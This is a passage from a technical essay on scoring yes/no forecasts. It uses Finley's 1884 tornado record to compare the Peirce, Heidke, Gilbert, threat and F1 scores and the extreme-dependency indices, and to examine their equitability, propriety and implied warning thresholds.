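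Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher, published his score in November 1884. Beh sets out the derivation. Imagine that an infallible witness answers a share i of the questions and an ignorant witness answers the rest, saying "yes" a share j of the time. The hit rate is then i + (1 − i)j, because the infallible witness recognises every event and the ignorant one happens to say "yes" to a share j of them. The false-alarm rate is (1 − i)j, because only the ignorant witness raises false alarms. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves i, so

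i = H − F.

Finley's record is what we would expect if the infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant one had said "tornado" to 5.5% of the rest. W. J. Youden arrived at the same formula in 1950 for medical tests, where it is usually written as sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

Clayton proposed his score in 1927. It compares the chance of a tornado after an alarm (28%) with the chance after no alarm (0.9%). Köppen had compared the same two figures in 1893.

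In 1885 Doolittle multiplied the Peirce and Clayton scores together and got 0.142 for Finley. Phi is the square root of this product, with a minus sign if the forecaster does worse than chance. Doolittle's squared version lacks that sign, so it gives a perfect 1 to a forecaster who is wrong every time. Multiplying the squared version by n gives the chi-squared statistic, which is about 398 for Finley. Anything above 3.8 is conventionally considered too large to attribute to luck, so Finley was clearly not guessing.

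### Why the marks differ

Finley's surplus is the same in every row of the table, so the scores differ only in what they divide it by. The Peirce score divides it by 50.1 hits, the surplus of someone who predicts all 51 tornadoes and nothing else. The Clayton score divides it by 96.4, the surplus in a case where all 100 of his alarms come true. His Peirce score is nearly twice his Clayton score because he issued nearly twice as many alarms as there were tornadoes.

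If Finley had raised 49 fewer false alarms, he would have had 51 alarms for 51 tornadoes, and his Peirce, Clayton, Heidke and phi scores would all have been 0.54. These four scores agree whenever the frequency bias is 1. Matching percentiles, as in the previous section, makes the bias 1 and so removes most of the disagreement over which score to use.

The Gilbert score would still differ, at 0.37, because its divisor is the surplus plus all of the errors, while the Heidke divisor is the surplus plus half of them. It follows that

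Gilbert = Heidke/(2 − Heidke).

The two scores always rise and fall together, so they rank any set of forecasters in the same order. Quoting both as separate evidence counts the same result twice.

### Scores with no fixed zero

Neither the critical success index, also called the threat score, nor F1 corrects for chance. F1 is 2a/(2a + b + c) and is nearly mandatory in research on search engines and language processing. Ebert and Milne show that both scores exceed a guesser's score exactly when ad is greater than bc, so they do respond to skill. But the guesser's score changes from one table to the next.

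With Finley's totals, a guesser can expect a threat score of about 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02. In the invented year of rain forecasts from the first section, with 120 forecasts of rain and 105 wet days, a guesser can expect a threat score of 0.18 and an F1 of 0.31. A threat score of 0.15 would be about twelve times the score expected from guessing on Finley's totals, but worse than guessing on the rain totals. F1 has the same problem. If an event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, compared with Finley's 0.37.

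The statistician Ian Jolliffe defended F1 in 2016 for cases where the number of correct negatives is unknown, hard to define or so large that it swamps most other scores. Ebert and Milne reply, correctly, that without this number nobody can properly say whether a forecaster beat chance. But Jolliffe's concern applies even to Finley's forecasts, whose 2,680 correct negatives depend on dividing the country into 18 districts and forecasting twice a day. Smaller districts or shorter periods would have produced many more.

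The correction to the threat score is small for very rare events. As CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* points out, only about two of Finley's hits could have been luck, so his Gilbert score (0.216) is almost the same as his threat score (0.228). If the correct negatives keep growing while the other three counts stay fixed, each corrected score approaches an uncorrected one: Heidke approaches F1, Peirce the hit rate, and Clayton the share of alarms that came true. The correction matters most for common events, where a guesser gets many hits.

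### The case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only one in the literature that suits forecasts of rare and severe events. They say a skill measure should correct for chance, have the right "direction of fit", and penalise misses more than false alarms.

The requirement to correct for chance rules out accuracy and counts against F1 and the threat score. The requirement is hard to dispute, but it doesn't favour the Peirce score over the other four in the table, which also give a guesser zero.

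"Direction of fit" comes from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has bought the wrong thing, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the notes are wrong. Ebert and Milne say that a forecaster is like the detective, because forecasts should match the world, so a score should hold the weather fixed and measure how much better the forecasts could have been. The Peirce score does this. The Clayton score holds the forecasts fixed, so its best case is a tornado for every alarm, which Doolittle had already remarked would take a djinn. Ebert and Milne call the Heidke score incoherent because it calculates the deduction for luck from Finley's 100 alarms, then compares him with a perfect forecaster, who would have issued 51.

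This is a good reason to prefer the Peirce score for judging a forecaster, who can change the forecasts but not the weather. It is a weaker reason to reject the other scores. A person who hears an alarm cannot change the forecast and wants to know how much the danger has risen. The Clayton score measures that increase, and interpreting it doesn't require a djinn. Henry Farquhar, who pointed out the difference between the two scores in 1884, thought that either could be used "with perfect propriety". The Heidke score can also sensibly be read as the proportional reduction in errors compared with guessing, a reading that Ebert and Milne accept. A guesser with Finley's totals would be expected to make 147.4 errors, and Finley made 95, which is 36% fewer.

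For the weighting of errors, they compare two imaginary forecasters who each make six errors in 500 forecasts.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce | Heidke | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 489 | 0.823 | 0.619 | 0.498 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 489 | 0.498 | 0.619 | 0.823 |

Ebert and Milne think A is more skilful because a missed disaster is usually worse than a false alarm. A also has the higher Peirce score, but the two have equal Heidke scores, and B has the higher Clayton score.

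But A's record contains six events and B's contains ten, so the comparison breaks Ebert and Milne's own rule that the forecasters should face the same weather. A forecaster who faced B's ten events and made A's errors, one miss and five false alarms, would have nine hits. The Peirce score would be 0.89, against 0.50 for B, and the Heidke score would be 0.74, against 0.62. Only the Clayton score would still favour B, by 0.82 to 0.64. Ebert and Milne prove in an appendix that, for rare events, an extra miss lowers the Heidke score more than an extra false alarm does. They credit the score with giving "the right incentive", though in their example it appears to treat the two errors equally.

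So the Peirce and Heidke scores both penalise misses more heavily than false alarms, but by different amounts. If Finley had caught one more of the 51 tornadoes, one additional false alarm would have cancelled the gain in accuracy. It would have taken about four to cancel the gain in the Heidke or Gilbert score, and 54 to cancel it in the Peirce score.

### Skill or costs?

The figure of 54 is the number of occasions without a tornado divided by the number with one (2,752/51). It depends on how rare tornadoes are, not on how much damage they do. For an event that occurs once in a thousand cases, the Peirce score counts a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, whether the event is a dam failure or a harmless optical effect in the sky. For a severe event that occurs in 80% of cases, it counts a miss as only a quarter as bad as a false alarm. Ebert and Milne concede that the weighting would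 be a liability for common severe events, but the same objection applies to rare ones, because there is no reason to expect the harm from a miss to grow in exact proportion to rarity.

The weight is also very large in practice. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, while his Heidke score would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.23. CAWCR notes that for rare events the Peirce score is close to the hit rate, which a forecaster can raise just by issuing more alarms.

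Ebert and Milne anticipate this objection and answer that a skilful forecaster of disasters considers the consequences of being wrong. That seems true of a good warning service. But they also adopt Murphy's distinction between the quality of forecasts (how well they match events) and their value (how much they help users), and they say that their argument is only about quality. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a question about value. Two forecasters with identical knowledge of the atmosphere may raise alarms at different probabilities because they serve different people. Peirce also treated quality and value separately. In the short paper that introduced his score, he gave a separate formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of the value of forecasts.

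MET connects the two. In the usual economic model, a user either pays a fixed cost for protection or suffers a loss if the event happens. The Peirce score equals the value of the forecasts to a user whose cost divided by loss equals the base rate.

If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does m units, the errors in Finley's table do 72 + 23m units of harm. Never warning anyone would do 51m units, and always warning everyone would do 2,752.

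| Harm of a miss (m) | Never warn | Always warn | Finley's forecasts | Saving against the better constant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 2,752 | 118 | −16% |
| 10 | 510 | 2,752 | 302 | 41% |
| 54 | 2,754 | 2,752 | 1,314 | 52% |
| 150 | 7,650 | 2,752 | 3,522 | −28% |

The saving equals Finley's Peirce score at m = 54. For users with other values of m, it is lower and sometimes negative. Finley's forecasts beat both constant policies for anyone who thinks a miss is between 2.6 and 117 times as harmful as a false alarm. A scorer can report that range beside the four counts so that readers can compare it with their own estimate of the harm.

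The choice of score can change decisions. One method of forecasting avalanches finds the past days most similar to today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. Ebert and Milne discuss data from Switzerland, where the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3, and from Scotland, where the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. They recommend the lower settings, which produce more alarms. More than 130 avalanche paths threaten 40 km of the Trans-Canada Highway through Rogers Pass. Instead of choosing k by a score, the highway's operators could set it from estimates of what a closure costs and what an avalanche on the open road would cost.

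## Check what behaviour the score rewards

The avalanche forecasters in the previous section could raise their Peirce score by lowering k, without learning anything about avalanches. Before adopting a score, an evaluator should work out what someone who cared only about that score would do, and whether the people who rely on the forecasts would want them to do it.

Hedging originally meant issuing a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes in order to improve the expected score. Some writers instead use the word for forecasting an event more or less often than it happens because the score favours it. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, keep the older meaning but admit that it fits yes-or-no forecasts badly, because someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a tornado believes neither "yes" nor "no". For such forecasts it is more useful to ask whether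 guessing improves the expected score, and at what probability issuing an alarm starts to improve it.

### Equitable scores

In 1992, Gandin and Murphy set two requirements for an equitable score. First, everyone who guesses at random or always gives the same answer must have the same expected score, however often they say "yes". Second, the score must be a weighted sum of the four counts in the two-by-two table, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Only the Peirce score and simple rescalings of it meet both requirements.

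Without the first requirement, a guesser can outrank a skilled forecaster. Suppose an event happens in 50 of 100 cases. A skilled forecaster raises ten alarms, all correct, for a threat score of 10/50, or 0.20. A guesser who says "yes" 90 times can expect 45 hits, 45 false alarms and 5 misses, for a threat score of about 0.47. The forecaster beats a guesser who says "yes" only ten times (about 0.09), but could more than double the score by guessing "yes" nearly every time.

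Gilbert's score, the "equitable threat score", was meant to solve this problem, but Hogan and colleagues show that it isn't quite equitable. If an event happens in two of four forecasts, a guesser who raises two alarms at random gets both events with probability 1/6, one with probability 4/6 and neither with probability 1/6. Gilbert's score for these results is 1, 0 and −1/3, so the guesser's expected score is 1/9, while someone who always says "no" gets 0. This happens because subtracting the expected hits from the top and bottom of the ratio doesn't make its average zero. The Heidke score for the same results is 1, 0 and −1, so the guesser's expected score is 0.

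The expected score of a random forecaster is always positive and falls below 0.01 only when there are more than about 30 forecasts. For a guesser with Finley's alarm rate and 2,803 forecasts, it is 0.0001. The fault matters little in large samples, though Hogan and colleagues recommend replacing the name "equitable threat score" with "Gilbert skill score". Some scores designed for very rare events have the same fault to a much greater degree, as the next section explains.

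Hogan and colleagues also argue that the second requirement can be dropped. They suspect that Gandin and Murphy included it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. Its one advantage is that a weighted sum responds equally to an improvement at any level of skill. But it rules out scores that stay informative as events become very rare, and the first requirement doesn't depend on it. The Heidke score gives every guesser an expected score of zero, even though its weights depend on how often the forecaster raises the alarm. The Clayton and phi scores do the same, provided that the scorer gives zero to constant forecasts, for which both formulas divide zero by zero.

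Without the second requirement, a scorer can repair an inequitable score S by subtracting what guessers actually average:

S′ = (S − expected S of a guesser) / (perfect S − expected S of a guesser).

The guesser here must raise as many alarms as the forecaster did. In the four-forecast example, the Gilbert scores of 1, 0 and −1/3 become 1, −1/8 and −1/2, which brings the guesser's average to zero.

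Equitability only prevents forecasters from gaining by guessing. A forecaster with some skill may still gain by raising far more alarms than there are events. The Peirce and Heidke scores are both equitable, but they favour very different policies for that forecaster.

### The decision threshold behind each score

Imagine a doubtful case in which the event has probability p. If the event happens, an alarm turns a miss into a hit, which raises the score by some amount G. If it doesn't, the alarm turns a correct negative into a false alarm, which lowers the score by some amount L. The alarm improves the expected score when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so the score implies a decision threshold of

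p* = L/(G + L).

For accuracy, G and L are both 1/n, so the threshold is 0.5. For the Peirce score, G is 1/(a + c) and L is 1/(b + d), so the threshold is the base rate, (a + c)/n. For the threat score (CSI), G is 1/(a + b + c). A false alarm adds one to the denominator, which in a large table lowers the score by about CSI/(a + b + c), so L is about CSI × G and the threshold is about CSI/(1 + CSI). F1 has the same threshold because it rises and falls with the threat score. The same calculation for the Heidke score gives a threshold of s + Heidke × (½ − s), where s is the base rate. Gilbert's score has the same threshold as the Heidke score.

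| Score | Implied decision threshold | At Finley's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 50% |
| Heidke, Gilbert | s + Heidke × (½ − s) | 18.9% |
| Threat score, F1 | CSI/(1 + CSI) | 18.5% |
| Peirce | s | 1.8% |

The threat score's threshold depends on the forecaster's own record. To maximise the score, a forecaster with a threat score of 0.5 should warn at a probability of 33%, and one with a score of 0.1 at 9%, so worse forecasters should warn more readily. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2022), point out that this can work against a sensible warning policy. Forecasts made further ahead are usually less skilful, so a forecaster who pursues the threat score will issue early warnings at lower probabilities. A public service might want more confidence before issuing early warnings, because it will have to retract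 some of them.

The Peirce threshold depends on a base rate that nobody knows until the end of the period. Taggart and colleagues quote a rule for forecasters who start with no knowledge of the climate: warn when the probability exceeds (events so far + 1)/(forecasts so far + 2). Under this rule, the threshold is 50% before the first forecast and 2.9% after 100 forecasts with two events. The warning policy therefore changes from day to day for reasons unrelated to the danger.

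### Finley with 445 alarms

Suppose Finley had marked districts as favourable on much weaker evidence, and so had raised 445 alarms instead of 100 and caught 45 of the 51 tornadoes instead of 28.

| | Alarms | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Peirce | Heidke | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's record | 100 | 28 | 72 | 23 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Hypothetical record | 445 | 45 | 400 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

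The 345 extra alarms raise the Peirce score by two fifths and lower the Heidke score by more than half. Of these alarms, 17 (4.9%) were correct, which is well above the Peirce threshold of 1.8% but well below the Heidke threshold of 18.9%. About 90% of all alarms are now false, and there are almost nine alarms for every tornado.

Neither score can show which record is better, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does m times as much harm as a false alarm, as before, the hypothetical errors do 400 + 6m units of harm and Finley's do 72 + 23m. The two totals are equal when m is 328/17, or about 19.

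| Harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Least harmful of the four policies |
|---|---|
| Below 2.6 | Never warn |
| 2.6 to 19 | Finley's 100 alarms |
| 19 to 392 | The hypothetical 445 alarms |
| Above 392 | Always warn |

A ratio above 19 is easy to defend if an alarm sends people to the cellar for half an hour and a miss may kill people, and the Peirce score then picks the better record. The ratio may well be below 19 if an alarm closes factories across a district for eight hours, or if people stop responding after nine of ten alarms have been false. In that case the Heidke score picks the better record. Either way, the score's weights match the user's priorities only by luck, because nobody consulted the user when choosing them.

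Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score is strongest for a service that considers a missed event about 54 times as bad as a false alarm, which is the ratio the score implies for Finley's tornadoes. The score gives no protection against excessive warnings at lower ratios.

The score is easier to justify for comparing forecasting systems. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, use it as their main yes-or-no measure to compare two ways of forecasting strong winds and heavy rain in south-eastern France one to six hours ahead. They move the Heidke and threat scores to an appendix because both depend on how common the event or the alarms are, which makes results hard to compare as the event threshold rises. This is a good reason when the aim is to measure how well each system separates events from non-events, since nobody has to act at the probability threshold used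 for the comparison. Their claim that the score also suits early warning and civil protection is harder to accept. As they note, the probability threshold that maximises the score for well-calibrated forecasts is the long-run frequency of the event, so a service that tried to maximise the score would warn of rare events at very low probabilities.

This is one reason Taggart and colleagues object to equitable scores for warnings. They write that if the base rate is below 1%, warning at a 1% chance improves the score even if the resulting false alarms destroy public trust. They also object that Gandin and Murphy's scores penalise misses and false alarms equally. For yes-or-no forecasts, each does lose one point, but a miss also forfeits the points a hit would have earned, which are (1 − s)/s, or 54 at Finley's base rate.

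### Choosing the threshold first

Taggart and colleagues reverse the usual order by having the people who design the service first decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, then basing the score on that decision. The penalty is α points for a miss, 1 − α for a false alarm and zero for a correct forecast. A forecaster minimises the expected penalty by warning whenever the probability of the event exceeds 1 − α. With α = 0.7, for example, the threshold is 30%, however rare the event is and however good the forecaster. This is the rule A/(A + M) from the first section, with the harms rescaled to add up to one. For services with several warning levels, the designers also weight each level by its importance.

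A test of the method used two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with warning levels at 50 and 100 mm and a decision threshold of 25%. An automated system and the official forecasts, which meteorologists had edited, received nearly equal penalties, and the difference was well within sampling error. A single skill score would not have shown that misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official one. It also would not have shown that the official forecasts would have scored 7% better with warnings at 34% instead of 25%, which suggests that their probabilities of heavy rain were somewhat too high.

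The fixed penalties are not equitable. Never warning gives an average penalty of α times the base rate, and always warning gives (1 − α) times the share of non-events. Both figures are easy to print beside the forecaster's penalty, as in the previous section with Finley's harm table. The scores also aren't comparable across values of α, because a very low or very high α makes the task easier. Taggart and colleagues intend the scores for tracking one service over time or ranking systems that could run the same service.

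Performance targets can distort behaviour as much as scores do. Each year, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims to catch at least 70% of fire weather events in each region while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of its warnings. Taggart and colleagues calculate that an idealised forecaster could start the year by warning whenever the chance of an event is at least about 30%. If, towards the end of the year, the hit rate is comfortably above 70% but too many warnings have been false alarms, the best way to meet both targets is to warn only when an event is nearly certain. People in the region would then get fewer warnings for the same danger because of the forecaster's record earlier in the year.

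### Proper or equitable

When forecasters give probabilities instead of alarms, they can be scored so that they get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Such a score is called proper. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a score cannot be both proper and equitable.

The proof treats the score as a penalty. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for forecasting p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q expects a penalty of

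(1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p).

If the score is proper, this expected penalty is lowest at p = q, so its slope there must be zero. The ratio of the slopes, S₀′(p)/S₁′(p), therefore equals −p/(1 − p) at every p. If the score is equitable, someone who always forecasts the same p must have the same long-run penalty whatever p they choose. With a base rate of s, that penalty is (1 − s)S₀(p) + sS₁(p), which is constant only if the ratio of the slopes is −s/(1 − s). Only the first ratio changes with p, so no score can be both proper and equitable.

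We can also show this without calculus. If honest forecasters do best, someone who knows only the base rate must do best by always forecasting it. Every other constant forecast must do worse, so constant forecasts cannot all score the same. Under the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), always forecasting Finley's base rate of 1.8% would give a penalty of 0.018. Always forecasting 10% would give 0.025, and always forecasting 50% would give 0.25. The first forecast has the lowest penalty because it matches how often tornadoes occur, even though none of the three distinguishes one day from another.

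Strictly, the argument applies only to scores for which no other forecast does as well as the honest one. Suppose a scorer fixes the base rate in advance, treats any probability above it as an alarm, and then applies the Peirce weights. Honest forecasters can't do better by lying, and all constant forecasters get the same expected score. But when a tornado occurs, a forecast of 2% earns as much as a forecast of 90%, so the score hardly measures probabilities. The proof also assumes that the penalty for each forecast doesn't depend on the other forecasts and outcomes. Many skill scores break this assumption because they take the base rate from the same sample. Jolliffe and Stephenson expect the conflict to hold for those scores too but don't prove it.

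They would give up equitability when scoring probabilities but keep it when scoring yes-or-no forecasts. This seems right. The penalty |outcome − p|, where p is the stated probability, shows the danger of giving up propriety. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0. For rare events nearly all honest probabilities are below 50%, so such a score would lead forecasters to replace nearly every warning with "no chance", and the evaluator would never see what they knew.

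Without equitability, zero skill no longer has a single meaning. A set of forecasts can score better than random probabilities but worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a better score than that of the best unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is the constant forecast of the base rate.

### A metric that is meant to stay stable

A recent proposal tries to remove the base rate from the choice of threshold altogether. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, observes that the cut-off that maximises F1 or phi moves towards an extreme as events become rarer, even if the forecasting model stays the same. He proposes a "rare-event-stable" metric,

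H/(αF + 1 − α),

where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and α a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much false alarms matter. His α therefore works in the opposite direction from that of Taggart and colleagues. The formula contains no base rate, so the best cut-off doesn't depend on it either.

In Nikolopoulos's simulations, events and non-events each have a fixed distribution of model scores between 0 and 1, and the base rate falls from 1% to one in a million. With moderate overlap between the two distributions, the best cut-off for F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99. The best cut-off for the new metric with α = 0.5 averaged 0.39 and varied little. But the best cut-off for balanced accuracy, which is the Peirce score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.24 to 0.60, although in his theory the base rate should not affect it. Each run had only 100 events, or 20 at the lowest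 base rates, so some of the drift that he attributes to the structure of the older metrics may be sampling noise.

Nikolopoulos also tested the metric on a public dataset of consumer loans in which 6.64% of the borrowers in the test sample defaulted. He kept the model's forecasts fixed and removed defaulters until only 0.1% of the sample had defaulted. As he did so, the best cut-off for F1 ranged from 16% to 71%. In his results, the new metric's cut-offs averaged 1%, 2% and 4% for the three values of α, although the abstract reports 4–9%. Relative to their averages, these cut-offs varied at least as much as F1's (0.35 to 0.52, compared with 0.34). He points out that they moved little in absolute terms, but they were close to zero, where a small movement can considerably change the number of borrowers flagged.

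A more basic problem is that the same cut-off on a model's score can correspond to different probabilities of the event in different samples. If a 4% forecast was accurate in the full loan sample, a borrower with that forecast has only about a 0.06% chance of default once most defaulters are removed from the sample. A lender who keeps the 4% cut-off in the reduced sample accepts about 1,700 false alarms for one more hit.

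Nikolopoulos justifies this by assuming that the harm from a miss grows in proportion to 1/s as events become rarer. The expected harm from misses is s times the harm of each miss times (1 − H), so under his assumption the base rate cancels out. Missing a one-in-a-million event must then be 10,000 times as harmful as missing a one-in-a-hundred event. The assumption may roughly hold when rarer events are more severe, as with higher floods. It doesn't hold in his own test, where a default costs the lender the same amount however many other defaulters the researcher has deleted. For a lender who considers a missed default 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the ordinary cost rule gives a cut-off of 1/21, or 4.8%, while his calibration gives about 1%.

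The Peirce score rests on the same assumption, but it gives zero to both constant forecasters. Under the new metric, someone who always raises the alarm has H = F = 1 and scores 1/(α + 1 − α), which is 1 for every α, while someone who never raises it has H = F = 0 and scores 0. A guesser who raises the alarm half the time scores about 0.67 at α = 0.5. The metric therefore fails Gandin and Murphy's first requirement, and guessers can improve their scores by raising more alarms.

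| Forecaster | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never forecasts a tornado | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finley's record | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| Hypothetical Finley with 445 alarms | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.54 |
| Always forecasts a tornado | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect forecaster | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

At two of the three values of α that Nikolopoulos used in his loan test, Finley scores lower than someone who forecasts a tornado in every district twice a day. At α = 0.10, that person gets 90% of the perfect score. An evaluator who wants the decision threshold to stay the same as events become rarer would do better to fix the relative harm of misses and false alarms, as Taggart and colleagues do, and let the number of alarms fall with the number of events.

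## Score events that are very rare

Most of the scores described so far shrink towards zero as the event becomes rarer, whatever the forecaster's ability. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) showed this in *The extreme dependency score*, using 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir observatory in Scotland from 1998 to 2003. They compared the forecasts with random guessing and with persistence, which predicts the same rainfall as in the previous six hours. They matched percentiles so that each method forecast as many events as occurred.

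As the event threshold increased, accuracy rose towards 1 for all three methods, including guessing. The Peirce and Gilbert scores fell towards 0, but the odds ratio, ad/bc, kept rising for the Met Office forecasts. Whether the forecasts seemed to get better or worse as the rain got heavier therefore depended on which score was used.

The cause is that the cells of the two-by-two table shrink at different rates. Let s be the base rate. For rare events, the hit rate of real forecasting systems tends to follow

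H ≈ κs^δ,

where κ and δ are constants that depend on the system. If δ is above zero, hits shrink faster than events do, and misses and false alarms make up a growing share of what remains. For the Met Office forecasts, Stephenson and colleagues put δ at about 0.21. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 cases if a forecaster followed this pattern exactly, with κ = 1.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
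|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 6,140 | 377 | 23 |
| Misses (and as many false alarms) | 3,860 | 623 | 77 |
| Accuracy | 0.923 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Peirce and Heidke scores | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Gilbert score | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Odds ratio | 35 | 95 | 390 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a forecaster with a Peirce score of 0.23 catches 23% of events, while a guesser would catch 0.1%, so the score is better than it looks beside 0.57. The scores can still rank systems at a single event threshold. At Eskdalemuir, the Met Office forecasts still scored higher than persistence, and persistence higher than guessing, although the gaps became hard to see. Rarity makes the scores misleading when they are compared across thresholds or against a fixed pass mark.

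### More events, or a different problem?

A score can also change because one sample happens to contain more events than another. People often confuse this with the shrinkage at Eskdalemuir. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) separate the two effects in *Extremal Dependence Indices*.

A score is base-rate independent if it can be calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alone. This is useful because such a score can stay the same when events become more common. For example, the share of sick patients who test positive on a medical test stays the same however many people catch the disease. Similarly, a wetter year adds cases to the "event" column of the table without changing the proportions of hits and misses, as long as the extra events are of the same kind as before.

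Ferro and Stephenson illustrate this with three invented sets of 1,000 forecasts. The table adds the Heidke and Peirce scores to theirs. The next subsection explains the last four rows.

| | First period | Second period, same forecaster | Second period, changed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, false alarms, misses, correct negatives | 55, 45, 45, 855 | 165, 35, 135, 665 | 195, 105, 105, 595 |
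| Base rate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Heidke | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Peirce | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Extreme dependency score (EDS) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Symmetric EDS (SEDS) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Extremal dependence index (EDI) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Symmetric EDI (SEDI) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Only the number of events changes between the first two columns. The EDS falls by 0.25 and the Heidke score rises by 0.05, so someone tracking this forecaster over time would report a decline using the EDS or an improvement using the Heidke score, though the forecaster hasn't changed. The Peirce score correctly stays at 0.50. It also stays at 0.50 in the last column, where the forecaster has changed, because the score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate and both rise by 0.10.

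Raising the event threshold changes the forecasting problem. A day with 30 mm of rain counts as an event at a threshold of 25 mm but as a non-event at 50 mm, so the event and non-event columns both contain different kinds of day. The hit rate usually falls, and every score built on it can fall too. The Peirce score shrinks towards zero at Eskdalemuir even though it doesn't depend on the base rate. Comparisons between summer and winter need the same caution, because both the base rate and the forecaster's skill may change if different kinds of storm bring the rain.

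### From EDS to SEDI

Since hits normally die away as events become rarer, Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how fast they do so. Their extreme dependency score is

EDS = 2 ln(s) / ln(a/n) − 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm and a/n is the share of all cases that were hits. It comes from a statistic that extreme-value researchers use to describe how strongly two quantities, such as the heights of waves at two harbours, reach their extremes together.

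As events become very rare, the EDS approaches a limit, λ, and the number of hits shrinks in proportion to s^(2/(1 + λ)). If the event becomes ten times rarer, a perfect forecaster (λ = 1) has ten times fewer hits, while a guesser who raises as many alarms as there are events (λ = 0) has a hundred times fewer. At Eskdalemuir the EDS levelled off at about 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.35 for persistence, so an event ten times rarer would mean about 16 and 30 times fewer hits, respectively. Both were already close to these values at a threshold of 5 mm, so the scorer didn't need many extreme storms to tell them apart.

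The limit leaves out the constant κ. A system with λ = 0.35 and κ = 1 catches more events than one with λ = 0.65 and κ = 0.3 until the base rate falls to about 1.1%. A user who cares about events at a base rate of 3% would therefore choose the wrong system by comparing limits. The limit also does not distinguish between systems whose hit rates level off above zero, since λ is 1 whether the hit rate stays at 10% or at 90%. Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit rate levels off like this. *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes* (2021) favours an index of the same type as the critical success index over this limit, partly because it is easier to interpret.

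A more serious fault is that the EDS ignores false alarms. Someone who always forecasts the event has no misses and scores a perfect 1. A decision threshold of zero therefore maximises the score.

In 2009 Robin Hogan and two co-authors replaced one of the two base rates in the formula with q, the share of cases in which the forecaster raised an alarm:

SEDS = ln(sq) / ln(a/n) − 1.

Always raising the alarm now scores 0. The score still depends on the base rate, falling from 0.59 to 0.56 in the table, but much less than the EDS does.

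Ferro and Stephenson removed the base rate altogether. The EDS is the same as (ln s − ln H)/(ln s + ln H), and if a forecaster raises as many alarms as there are events, F is close to s when events are rare. They therefore put F in its place:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

For the first period in the table, H is 0.55 and F is 0.05, so the EDI is (−2.996 + 0.598)/(−2.996 − 0.598) = 0.67. The EDI can also be written as ln(F/H) / ln(FH). Their other index adds the factors 1 − H, for misses, and 1 − F, for correct negatives:

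SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[FH(1 − F)(1 − H)].

With the same rates, this is −3.145/−4.443 = 0.71. The extra factors keep the score the same if the scorer relabels events as non-events. They hardly matter for very rare events, and with matched percentiles all four scores approach the same λ.

Finley's tornado forecasts and the previous section's hypothetical record with 445 alarms show how differently the four scores behave before they reach that limit.

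| | Finley's 100 alarms | 445 alarms | Always forecast a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDS | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1 |
| SEDS | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0 |
| EDI | 0.72 | 0.88 | Undefined |
| SEDI | 0.75 | 0.87 | Undefined |

Like the Peirce score, the EDI and SEDI are higher for the record with nine alarms per tornado. Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms get the same EDI as about 37 hits and 400 false alarms, so about nine more hits make up for 328 more false alarms. The EDI is 1, its maximum, whenever there are no misses, however many alarms were false.

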